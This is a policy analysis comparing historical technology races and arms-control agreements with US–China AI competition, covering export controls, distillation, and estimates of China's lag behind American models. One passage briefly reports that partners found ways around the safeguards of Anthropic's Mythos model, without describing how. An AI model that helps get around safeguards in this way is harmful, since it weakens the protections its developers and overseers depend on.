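The United States built the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first. Germany had decided in 1942 against an all-out effort, but the Allies did not know this. In late 1944, an American intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that the German project was far from producing a bomb. The Manhattan Project did not slow down. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left for reasons of conscience after learning that Germany had given up. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that his staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

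The Manhattan Project's leaders had reasons to continue besides competition with Germany. The war with Japan was still going on, the project had already built its enormous plants, and some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union. Although the case cannot show what the project would have done with no enemy at all, it shows that a race can continue after the original rival drops out, because the people in charge find new uses for the technology and new rivals to worry about. If China stopped developing advanced AI, the United States might still keep developing it.

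The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. Stalin gave the Soviet project top priority after Hiroshima, spies supplied the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949. The CIA had thought the first test was most likely to come in 1953. The United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union or force it out of Eastern Europe. This is some evidence against the belief that whoever gets a decisive technology first will dominate, though the United States had few bombs at the start, and AI might be easier to use for coercion.

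### A rival that was further behind than it looked

In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. The Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961, but American intelligence had estimated in 1958 that it could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged American fears of a Soviet lead by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this supposed "missile gap" in 1960 and won.

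Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. Kennedy still asked Congress in March for money to speed up the missile programme. By September, satellite photographs had brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, but the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force wanted many more, and Congress expected a large number. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

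Spending rose because of the false belief and did not fall after the belief was corrected. The build-up also gave the Soviet Union a reason to expand its own force, which overtook the American one in land-based missiles around 1970. Rendall and colleagues liken AI companies' lobbying about China to past cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles, which were higher than the Army's and Navy's, fit that description.

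U-2 spy flights helped Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, hold spending down because they had found no sign of a Soviet crash programme. But he could not publish the evidence without revealing its source. A government that knows its AI rival is far behind could face the same difficulty.

### Deadlines

In May 1961 Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The Soviet Union did not formally approve its own landing programme until August 1964, so for three years the United States was racing a rival that had not formally committed to the same goal.

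In January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch opened inwards, so the crew could not get out in time. Gene Kranz, a flight director, recalled telling his staff afterwards that they had been too eager to keep to the schedule. Three months later, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute on his Soyuz spacecraft failed. Soviet managers had launched him even though earlier uncrewed test flights had gone badly.

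The fire kept American astronauts on the ground for about 21 months. NASA redesigned the spacecraft, but the pressure continued. In December 1968 it sent the second crewed Apollo flight around the Moon, partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because the CIA thought a Soviet crew might get there first. The risky flight succeeded. The deadline probably made the programme more dangerous, but NASA also lost 14 astronauts in the shuttle accidents of 1986 and 2003, when it had no rival to beat. In all these cases the danger fell mainly on the crews, so the cases are weak evidence of how a government treats a risk to people in other countries.

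NASA's share of the federal budget began to fall before the race to the Moon was over. Kantor and Whalley show that it rose from 0.9 percent in 1961 to 4.4 percent in 1966, three years before the landing, but was down to 1.9 percent in 1970. From 1975 to the end of the century it stayed between 0.75 and 1 percent. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in 1972, and nobody landed there in the following half century. The Soviet Union abandoned its own landing programme in the mid-1970s, after its Moon rocket had failed four times, and concentrated on space stations. Its retreat resembles the discouragement effect, though it kept trying for several years after it had lost.

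Supersonic airliners are a clearer case of a race to deploy. Britain and France built Concorde together, and the Soviet Union built the similar Tu-144. The Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. In 1973 a Tu-144 broke up at the Paris air show, killing all six people on board and eight on the ground. The Tu-144 began carrying mail in December 1975, less than four weeks before Concorde's first commercial flight, but did not carry paying passengers until November 1977. Passenger service ended seven months later, after 55 flights.

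The timing suggests that Soviet officials cared more about the date of the first flight than about having a useful airliner. Concorde lasted until 2003, but only two airlines bought it. The treaty between Britain and France, which gave neither country a way to withdraw, explains its survival better than rivalry with Moscow does. The British government wanted to cancel the aircraft in 1964 but feared that France would sue. Rivalry can therefore lead a country to first deploy a technology sooner without making it worth using, and the technology may never be widely adopted.

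### Agreements to hold back

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present AI race with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s, and calls for a détente based on AI arms control. The rivals of that period made several agreements, and how much each side could observe of the other shaped the terms and the results.

| Agreement | What the other side could observe | What it could not observe | Result |
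|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | Explosions in the air | Preparations for new tests | The Soviet Union resumed testing without warning |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Explosions in the air, in space and under water | Some small explosions underground, which the treaty allows | Testing moved underground |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Interceptor sites and large radars | Research in laboratories | US satellites found an illegal Soviet radar in 1983, and the United States withdrew in 2002 |
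| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Missile silos and submarines | The number of warheads inside each missile | Both sides put more warheads on their missiles |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Very little | Work inside laboratories and factories | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |

The nuclear testing moratorium is the closest of these cases to a pause in AI development. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, with no inspectors and no treaty. The pause held for almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States responded with a small underground test within two weeks but took nearly eight months to begin a large series of atmospheric tests. Other states could detect a Soviet test, so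 the advantage came from preparing in secret while the other side's testing teams stood idle.

After that experience, the American military chiefs supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that the United States kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume testing. The negotiators had hoped to ban all tests, but telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake might require a visit to the site, and they could not agree on the number of visits. The United States wanted seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. So they banned only the tests they could detect from a distance. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not stop the development of weapons, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it. France and China did not sign, and both later tested weapons in the air.

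The agreements of 1972 relied on satellites for verification, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. A missile silo takes many months to dig and cannot move, so a satellite will find it. But photographs of a silo do not show how many warheads the missile carries, and SALT I did not limit warheads. Both countries therefore increased their forces while keeping to the agreement. An AI agreement that limited large data centres but ignored better algorithms could have a similar result.

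The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences because each side feared that it would have to build more missiles if the other could shoot them down. Limiting defences removed one reason to race, and both governments could see that they gained from it. The Soviet Union violated the treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, but the radar was hundreds of metres long and took years to build, so the United States could protest long before it was ready. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

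Compliance was harder to check for biological weapons. A vaccine factory can also produce anthrax and would look the same from outside, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections. Richard Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

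The United States stopped and the Soviet Union continued, which fits the first premise of the argument against pausing. But the United States lost little by stopping, because its nuclear weapons still deterred any kind of Soviet attack. The precedent's relevance to AI depends on whether the side that paused could still defend itself by other means.

### Why such agreements are rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring an arms agreement can show an enemy where to strike or how weak the other side is. If no level of monitoring can reveal enough to verify compliance without exposing such secrets, rivals arm even though both could save money by agreeing not to. The paper finds evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the competition between the great powers before the Second World War, and the Cold War. These three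 cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

The missile gap fits this theory well. Inspections in 1960 would have reassured the United States that the Soviet Union had few missiles, but they would also have revealed where those missiles were. Satellites later provided this information without Soviet consent. By 1972, openness was also less dangerous for the Soviet Union because its force was large enough to survive an attack by an enemy that knew where its silos were.

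The same trade-off has kept inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of American defences against biological attack. Counting AI chips, like counting missile silos, would reveal little else, but reading a developer's code would reveal the know-how that a rival wants. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that agreements on hardware would be much easier to reach than agreements that need close inspection of models.

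### Races that did not happen

Famous cases give a distorted picture of how often rivals race. Historians write about the atomic bomb and the Moon landing because governments pursued them to the end. The nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about $1 billion, is less well remembered. In 1958 an American magazine falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying one, but Kennedy cancelled the American project in 1961. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, although Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 were already flying and supporters warned that the United States would lose its leadership. In both cases, warnings about foreign rivals failed to save the project because the technology looked too expensive for what it would do.

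Milner and Solstad's statistical study does not remove this selection bias. It includes calm periods as well as tense ones, but it covers 20 technologies that many countries came to use widely. A technology that every government considered and rejected would not be in the data, so the study cannot show whether rivalry makes states more likely to adopt something they would be better off without.

Treaties also have a selection problem, because states most readily give up weapons they do not much want. Nixon's advisers, for example, thought biological weapons added little for a country that had nuclear ones. The treaties that rivals signed therefore probably make restraint look easier than it would be for a technology that both sides consider decisive. Secret breaches add to the error. The Biological Weapons Convention would have looked like a success in 1978, when the Soviet Union was secretly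 violating it.

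## How rivalry has sped up and slowed AI deployment in the United States and China

American officials justify many AI policies by pointing to China, but they might have adopted some of them anyway. Nobody can observe either country without its rival, so researchers have to infer the effect of rivalry from indirect evidence. Such evidence includes whether a government was already pursuing the same policy for other reasons, and whether companies wanted the opposite. Commercial demand cannot explain why a state stops its own companies from buying or selling what they want to.

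### The American action plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) presents AI as a contest for global dominance and compares it to the space race. It calls for faster permits, more electricity and federal land for data centres to speed up development. It also proposes speeding up use by creating places where companies can test AI under relaxed rules, and by giving federal employees access to language models if their work could benefit. According to the plan, slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, was holding the country back more than any shortage of models.

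Progress on America's AI Action Plan has been mostly administrative. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan. By late August 2026 the administration had completed 7 and partly carried out 54. Another 9 were in progress, and nobody outside the government could verify the remaining 33. Two data-centre projects had entered a programme for faster federal permits, and the Department of Energy had announced about $1.9 billion for upgrading power lines. But the Wilson Center found no completed data centres, new power supplies or shorter waits for permits and grid connections resulting from the plan.

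Much of this might have happened without the rivalry with China. The Department of Energy identified 16 possible sites for data centres in April 2025, three months before the plan. The instruction to remove rules that hinder AI was based on a January 2025 order to cut regulation across the government. A president who wanted less regulation and more energy production would probably have made data centres easier to build anyway. The rivalry may still have made these measures a higher priority and harder to oppose.

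The same is true of the campaign against state AI laws. The plan proposed withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules, but said states could still pass "prudent laws". In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered officials to identify state laws to challenge. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), opens with American leadership and dominance. A later fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), stresses the cost to companies of complying with different laws in different states. Companies would dislike that cost even if China had no AI industry. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to sue over such laws, and in March the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them.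 Overriding a state law speeds up release only if the law would have delayed it, for instance by requiring tests first.

Rivalry has a clearer role in the plan's proposals for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The plan calls on defence and intelligence officials to regularly compare how widely American and rival security services use AI, and to adjust American programmes accordingly. This would tie the pace of American deployment directly to a rival's. In principle, finding that the rival was behind could justify more caution, but the United States kept building missiles after it learned that the missile gap did not exist. A presidential memorandum has since directed agencies to speed up their access to advanced models. China's armed forces have similar aims, and a 2019 Chinese defence white paper predicted that warfare would come to rely on AI.

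The European Union has delayed some duties under its AI Act, partly to stay competitive. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The technical standards companies needed in order to comply were also late, so the EU might have delayed these rules even without foreign competition.

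### China's AI Plus programme

China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for AI use in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). It wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. To meet these targets, it promises public funding, government purchases, training and more tolerance of failed trials. A follow-up plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (English translation by CSET), calls for choosing 1,000 companies as models for others.

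The targets are hard to interpret. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the government has given no guidance on how to measure penetration. The State Council counts phones, computers, cars, home appliances and wearables with AI features as smart devices. China could therefore get much of the way to 70 percent as people replace old phones, even if factories and offices worked as before.

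The State Council gives domestic reasons for the programme, including higher productivity, new industries and better public services, and does not present it as a race with the United States. China also had an "Internet Plus" programme in 2015, before competition over AI became so prominent. China would probably have promoted AI in factories and hospitals without an American rival. Rivalry more plausibly explains the programme's support for Chinese AI chips and the software that runs on them, because American export controls made both more urgent.

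By making chips scarce, the controls can slow work on China's most capable models, but they may also encourage developers to make small models that spread easily because factories can afford them. One way to make such models is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, according to a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, republished by Head Topics as *Chinese entities use US AI model outputs for distillation*. A former Alibaba engineer said that when computing power is scarce, a team can pay for one difficult answer from an American model and reuse it many times in training.

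### American export controls

The United States restricts China's access to chips because of the rivalry between the two countries, but the controls have not become steadily stricter, and officials have left some rules unenforced.

| Date | Change | Effect on Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | The United States and the Netherlands block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines | Slower |
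| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of advanced chips | Slower, though Nvidia soon sold permitted versions |
| November 2023 | Chinese-owned companies need licences for advanced chips wherever they are located | Slower, where enforced |
| December 2024 | The United States bans sales of the fast memory that AI chips need | Slower |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes wider limits on chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule | None, because nobody enforced it |
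| January 2026 | The United States begins to consider sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case | Faster, if Beijing allows purchases |
| November 2026 | Suppliers need licences for chips in overseas data centres that rent much computing power to Chinese companies | Slower |

The January 2026 change ended the presumption that officials would refuse a licence. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply before they can sell to China. In May the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 rule requires a licence for a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary just as it does for the parent.

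US chip export controls make China's AI developers slower than they would otherwise be, but the developers can still get faster from year to year. In Reuters' *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules*, published in May 2023, experts estimated that Nvidia's H800, a chip the controls allowed, would take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks than Nvidia's fastest American chips. Yet the Chinese company Tencent expected the H800 to cut the training time for its largest AI system from 11 days to 4.

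Chinese companies later got around the controls by renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. China also imported servers from both countries. After Washington threatened to restrict chip exports to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and this stricter enforcement cut those imports by about 80 percent.

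The November 2026 rule directly covers renting. It applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so 300 of them would contain about 2,400, more than three times the limit if they were H100s. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre if the owner later rents them to Chinese customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

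Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists an exemption for American-owned buyers in these countries, who must report monthly. The licence requirement for data centres exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, so it should affect language model training more than this common use of AI. Officials will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the effect depends heavily on how many licences they grant.

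### Whether the controls are slowing Chinese developers

The most direct evidence is a Reuters report from late November 2026, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It covers two Chinese developers, Z.AI and Moonshot AI, and relies on unnamed people familiar with their plans. Neither company responded to Reuters.

| Claim | Source | Status |
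|---|---|---|
| Z.AI had not released its GLM-5.5 model in November as planned | Two people | Happened |
| Safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay | One of them | A judgement about the cause |
| The new chip rule could delay GLM-5.5 from year-end to early 2027 or later | The same person | Forecast |
| Safeguards against distillation have slowed Moonshot | One person | Happened, by an unknown amount |
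| Moonshot's usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more | One person | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all overseas computing power |

The new rule had been in force for about a week when Z.AI missed its release date, and data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain licences. The delay is therefore poor evidence about the rule's effect, though it is some evidence about American companies' efforts to stop copying. AI developers also miss release dates for ordinary technical reasons. A columnist in the Hindustan Times nonetheless claimed, citing Reuters, that the new controls were "palpably slowing" China within weeks.

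Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so its next would normally come in January 2027. One source expects it around the middle of 2027 if the company loses its overseas computing power, a delay of roughly six months. Moonshot has reportedly already abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia. If true, this is firmer evidence that restrictions are changing what the company does.

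Both companies are also adapting. Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size. According to Reuters's sources, Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy. If these measures worked well, the forecasts would be too pessimistic.

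US restrictions affect Chinese companies that use AI much less than those that develop it. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the venture capitalist Bob Chen calls the chip and distillation restrictions together a "total lockdown" in the short term. But Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, says the effect on businesses that build AI into their products has been minimal. Few of them train their own models, and those that do can manage without the most powerful chips.

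### Limits on buying and using a rival's technology

Beijing also restricts access to American chips. For example, it told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying the H200. The companies still wanted American hardware, and 80,000 Hours reports that this year they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, to run AI. Beijing's request is some of the clearest evidence that rivalry can lead a government to slow its own country's AI deployment, since the H200 was a better product that the companies could legally buy.

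Beijing may speed up AI deployment later by accepting delays now. Chinese chipmakers will improve faster if they have more customers, and executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips. But Chinese chipmakers still depend on foreign parts. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of this year's AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes for the rest.

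Both countries also keep out some of each other's models. In 2025 several American federal agencies and states banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices. The bans probably delay deployment little, because officials have domestic alternatives that are at least as capable, and many American businesses still download China's open models. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, where public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Chinese users lose more than American users do, because the strongest models are American.

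In June 2026 the US administration also temporarily restricted non-Americans' access to one of the country's own strongest models, Anthropic's Mythos. According to the Wilson Center, Anthropic's partners had found ways around the model's safeguards. Without foreign rivals, the government might have asked for stronger safeguards for everyone instead of treating foreigners differently. The restriction slowed deployment abroad without slowing development.

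### Commercial demand and adoption

Customers want AI whether or not governments are competing. The cloud-computing company Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet demand this year or next, so American customers can readily use chips that export controls keep out of China. Private companies are also starting to arrange financing for computing power before the government does. The action plan proposed a better financial market for computing power, but the government had not created one by August 2026, when Nvidia and six financial institutions announced preliminary agreements to set up financing platforms.

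Few adoption figures are comparable across the two countries, which makes it hard to tell how much governments have added to this demand. Microsoft researchers estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans and 16 percent of working-age Chinese used generative AI in the second half of 2025. They relied largely on data from Microsoft's products, which is weak evidence about China because most people there use Chinese chatbots. China's official internet survey had already found 515 million users in June 2025, about 37 percent of the population. More recently, 80,000 Hours put the monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot alone at about 380 million. Microsoft's estimate for China is therefore probably too low, and these figures don't establish that Americans use AI more.

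In 2024 the software company SAS surveyed decision-makers in several countries about generative AI. In China, 83 percent said their organisations used it, compared with 65 percent in the United States, but a larger share of American organisations had fully implemented it (24 percent, against 19 percent in China). The survey covered mostly larger organisations. The US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of all sizes, found that only about 18 percent of American firms were using any kind of AI around the beginning of 2026.

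The SAS survey came a year before both the American action plan and AI Plus, so the high use it found must be due to commercial demand and earlier policies. To measure the effect of AI Plus, a researcher would need to compare similar businesses with and without its funding, or provinces that began it at different times. National totals cannot separate the programme's effect from that of chatbots becoming better and cheaper after it began.

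### The cost of splitting the market

When countries stop trading technology, they lose foreign suppliers, customers and know-how. Diego Cerdeiro and co-authors at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2021 that a technological split could cost many economies about 5 percent of GDP. They modelled new trade barriers, labour and capital ending up in less productive industries, and foreign knowledge spreading more slowly. For an economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year, that is about two and a half years of growth.

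In a 2022 study, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers of the World Trade Organization found even larger losses for some regions. In their model, companies learn from the foreign goods they buy, so a trade barrier also slows later innovation. They divide the world into an American and a Chinese bloc according to countries' foreign policies. A complete split between the blocs lowers economic welfare by up to 12 percent in some regions, with the largest losses in poorer ones, which benefit most from richer countries' technology.

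Both estimates predate the chip controls of October 2022 and cover much more than AI. The actual loss may be smaller than estimated because the present split is only partial, or larger because neither model includes AI that speeds up research in every industry. The models also leave out the security benefits governments hope to gain. The results are therefore better evidence that a split slows the wider use of technology than of how much the AI controls will cost.

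### Effects by country and speed

The evidence for each country differs by speed, and most of it concerns the direction of the effect, without a reliable size.

| Country | Speed | Likely effect of rivalry | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Development | Somewhat faster | Export controls leave more chips for American buyers, and the plan favours data centres, though with no measured savings in time |
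| United States | Release | Unclear | Pressure for lighter rules may bring releases forward, but the government briefly limited foreign access to Mythos |
| United States | Use | Faster in the armed forces, little changed in business | Military plans respond to rivals, while business adoption was already high before the action plan |
| China | Development | Slower so far | Restrictions on chips, memory and distillation, partly offset by state support for domestic technology |
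| China | Release | Somewhat later | Anonymous reports of delays at two developers |
| China | Use | Small net effect so far | AI Plus has mainly domestic aims, and companies that apply AI report little harm from the chip controls |

The strongest evidence is that rivalry has slowed Chinese development, because chip controls have no commercial purpose and companies have spent heavily to get around them. It is harder to show that rivalry has sped up American development. American developers would compete for chips, electricity and customers even without a foreign rival, and the scarcity of all three limits how much a government can speed them up.

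## Estimates of what a US slowdown would do to China's position

China would overtake a slower United States only if its developers could keep advancing with fewer new American models to learn from. Whether that would happen depends on how far behind they are now and how much of their progress comes from copying American models.

### How far behind Chinese models are

American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index, which combines many capability tests. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested only cyber skills, found that the lag had shrunk. It was six to ten months for most of 2025, but in 2026 the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed frontier models that were four to seven months older, NDTV reports.

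The lag fluctuates because companies release models only every few months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from four American companies, according to the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

Small differences in scores can also correspond to a lag of months. Qi cites a Stanford report that puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart. On Epoch AI's index, models that anyone can download have trailed closed ones by 8 points since January 2026. Epoch AI equates that gap, about 5 percent of a leading model's score, to four months.

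Most of these figures compare release dates, which probably understates the American lead. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it immediately. The releases are seven months apart, but the Chinese company is nine months behind. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the lag to account for this, based on its author's personal estimate.

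### What accounts for the lag

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that China would be about 13 months behind the US without distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP converts that advantage into months based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens the lag by 6.5 months, to about what Epoch measures.

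Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like having four times as many chips, as 80,000 Hours puts it.

Distillation saves so much because the original training is expensive. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their computing power for methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from what works. A rival that collects the finished solutions can skip much of the trial and error.

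IFP calibrated its estimate against the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's work on distilling its R1 model. According to the Hindustan Times, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after DeepSeek trained it on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. But DeepSeek had full access to its own model's reasoning, whereas American companies now hide their models' reasoning from outsiders. A small model's large gain in mathematics also does not show how many months a frontier model would gain across all subjects.

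In an earlier IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) give similar figures on a different basis. They put the US computing advantage at 10 to 1 and the US lead at about eight months, and say that stopping distillation could add about seven more. They attribute the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and American AI companies have an interest in restrictions on Chinese rivals. Khan also gave the Hindustan Times its estimate that the lag could almost double without distillation, so the two estimates are not independent.

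ChinaTalk's adjustments do not quite fit the calculation either. Adding 6.5 months from distillation to a true lag of nine months gives 15.5 months, more than the 13 that computing power is supposed to explain. Either the other 2.5 months come from better American research or data, or one of the estimates is wrong.

The size of the US computing advantage depends on what is counted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at 9 to 1 between the two countries but about 3.5 to 1 between a leading American company and its Chinese counterpart. The Hoover Institution's *America and China* gives a ratio of 7 to 1. The table converts each ratio into months at IFP's rate.

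| Source | What it compares | American advantage | Lead from computing power alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, citing IFP | Leading companies | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Fist and colleagues | Countries | 10 to 1 | 10.8 months |
| Parrack | Countries | 9 to 1 | 10.3 months |
| Hoover Institution | Countries | 7 to 1 | 9.1 months |
| Parrack | One company on each side | 3.5 to 1 | 5.9 months |

The figure in the last row is smaller than the lag Epoch measures, even before subtracting anything for distillation. If that ratio is right, a doubling must be worth more than 3.25 months or American companies must have other advantages. The conversion rate is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years.

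### Limiting computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. One restricts research, for instance by capping how much computing power companies devote to it or how much they automate it with AI. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a chunk of the American lead, but probably not all of it. At IFP's rate, halving the computing power would shorten the lead by about three months.

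The table starts from a true lag of nine months, two of which come from American companies holding models back. In the middle column, distillation recovers less time when released American models have a smaller lead, while in the last column it always recovers 6.5 months.

| Research computing power that American companies keep | True lag if distillation helps less as the gap narrows | True lag if distillation always recovers 6.5 months |
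|---|---|---|
| All | 9 months | 9 months |
| Half | 7.3 months | 5.8 months |
| A quarter | 5.6 months | 2.5 months |

The lag would settle at these levels if computing power kept growing equally fast in both countries. But if a cap froze American computing power while China's doubled every year, the 16-fold advantage would be gone in four years, and distillation could close the gap well before that. The starting ratio also matters, because a company with 3.5 times its rival's computing power would have less than the rival if it kept only a quarter.

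Parrack proposes setting the limit relative to China. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, because researchers can run more experiments at once but cannot split every task. An American company could then match a Chinese company's research speed with a fraction of its own chips, or use twice its rival's computing power and still pull ahead. He may be too optimistic, since the Chinese company can add what it copies to its own research. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that China is not falling further behind, even though it has far fewer chips.

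This kind of slowdown in development need not reduce the use of AI, and could speed up its deployment. Suppose the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1. If China puts half its computing power into research and the United States matches that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running AI in businesses and the armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5.

The effect of limits on automated research is harder to assess because it is unclear how much automation is speeding up progress. Fist and colleagues report that Anthropic's tests suggest faster growth in capabilities, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. If automation has had little effect so far, forgoing it would slow progress only slightly now. If it later makes research much faster, a country that forgoes it could lose ground faster than the table indicates. China would also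 need chips to run automated researchers, so its chip shortage would still slow it down.

### Holding finished models back

In ChinaTalk's other scenario, US companies delay releasing models by six months but continue development as before. Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. If distillation and similar methods put China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise be, the balance between the two countries might hardly change.

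The table shows how the effect of a US slowdown on China's position depends on China's reliance on American releases. China's public lag is seven months today, and its true lag is nine. In the two middle cases, distillation again recovers less time when released American models have a smaller lead.

| Case | Public lag | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 7 months | 9 months |
| Six more months of holding, and China does not depend on American releases | 1 month | 9 months |
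| The same, if distillation is now worth 2 months | 2.3 months | 10.3 months |
| The same, if distillation is now worth 6.5 months | 3.9 months | 11.9 months |
| The same, if China always stays seven months behind American releases | 7 months | 15 months |

The public lag stays the same only in the last case, in which Chinese progress depends entirely on American releases. If distillation is worth 6.5 months, the public lag would shrink by about three months, while the true lag would grow by about three months. The true lag does not shrink in any of these cases, because American research continues at full speed. Delaying releases could therefore offset a limit on research. If American companies halved their research computing power and held models for six more months, the true lag would settle at about ten months.

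The public lag matters most for sales, and the true lag matters most for military and intelligence uses if the government has access to unreleased models. But holding models back for longer would not remove the dangers of AI that companies use internally, including in their own research. It would also delay access for people who could use the models to defend against cyberattacks.

### Ways China could keep up

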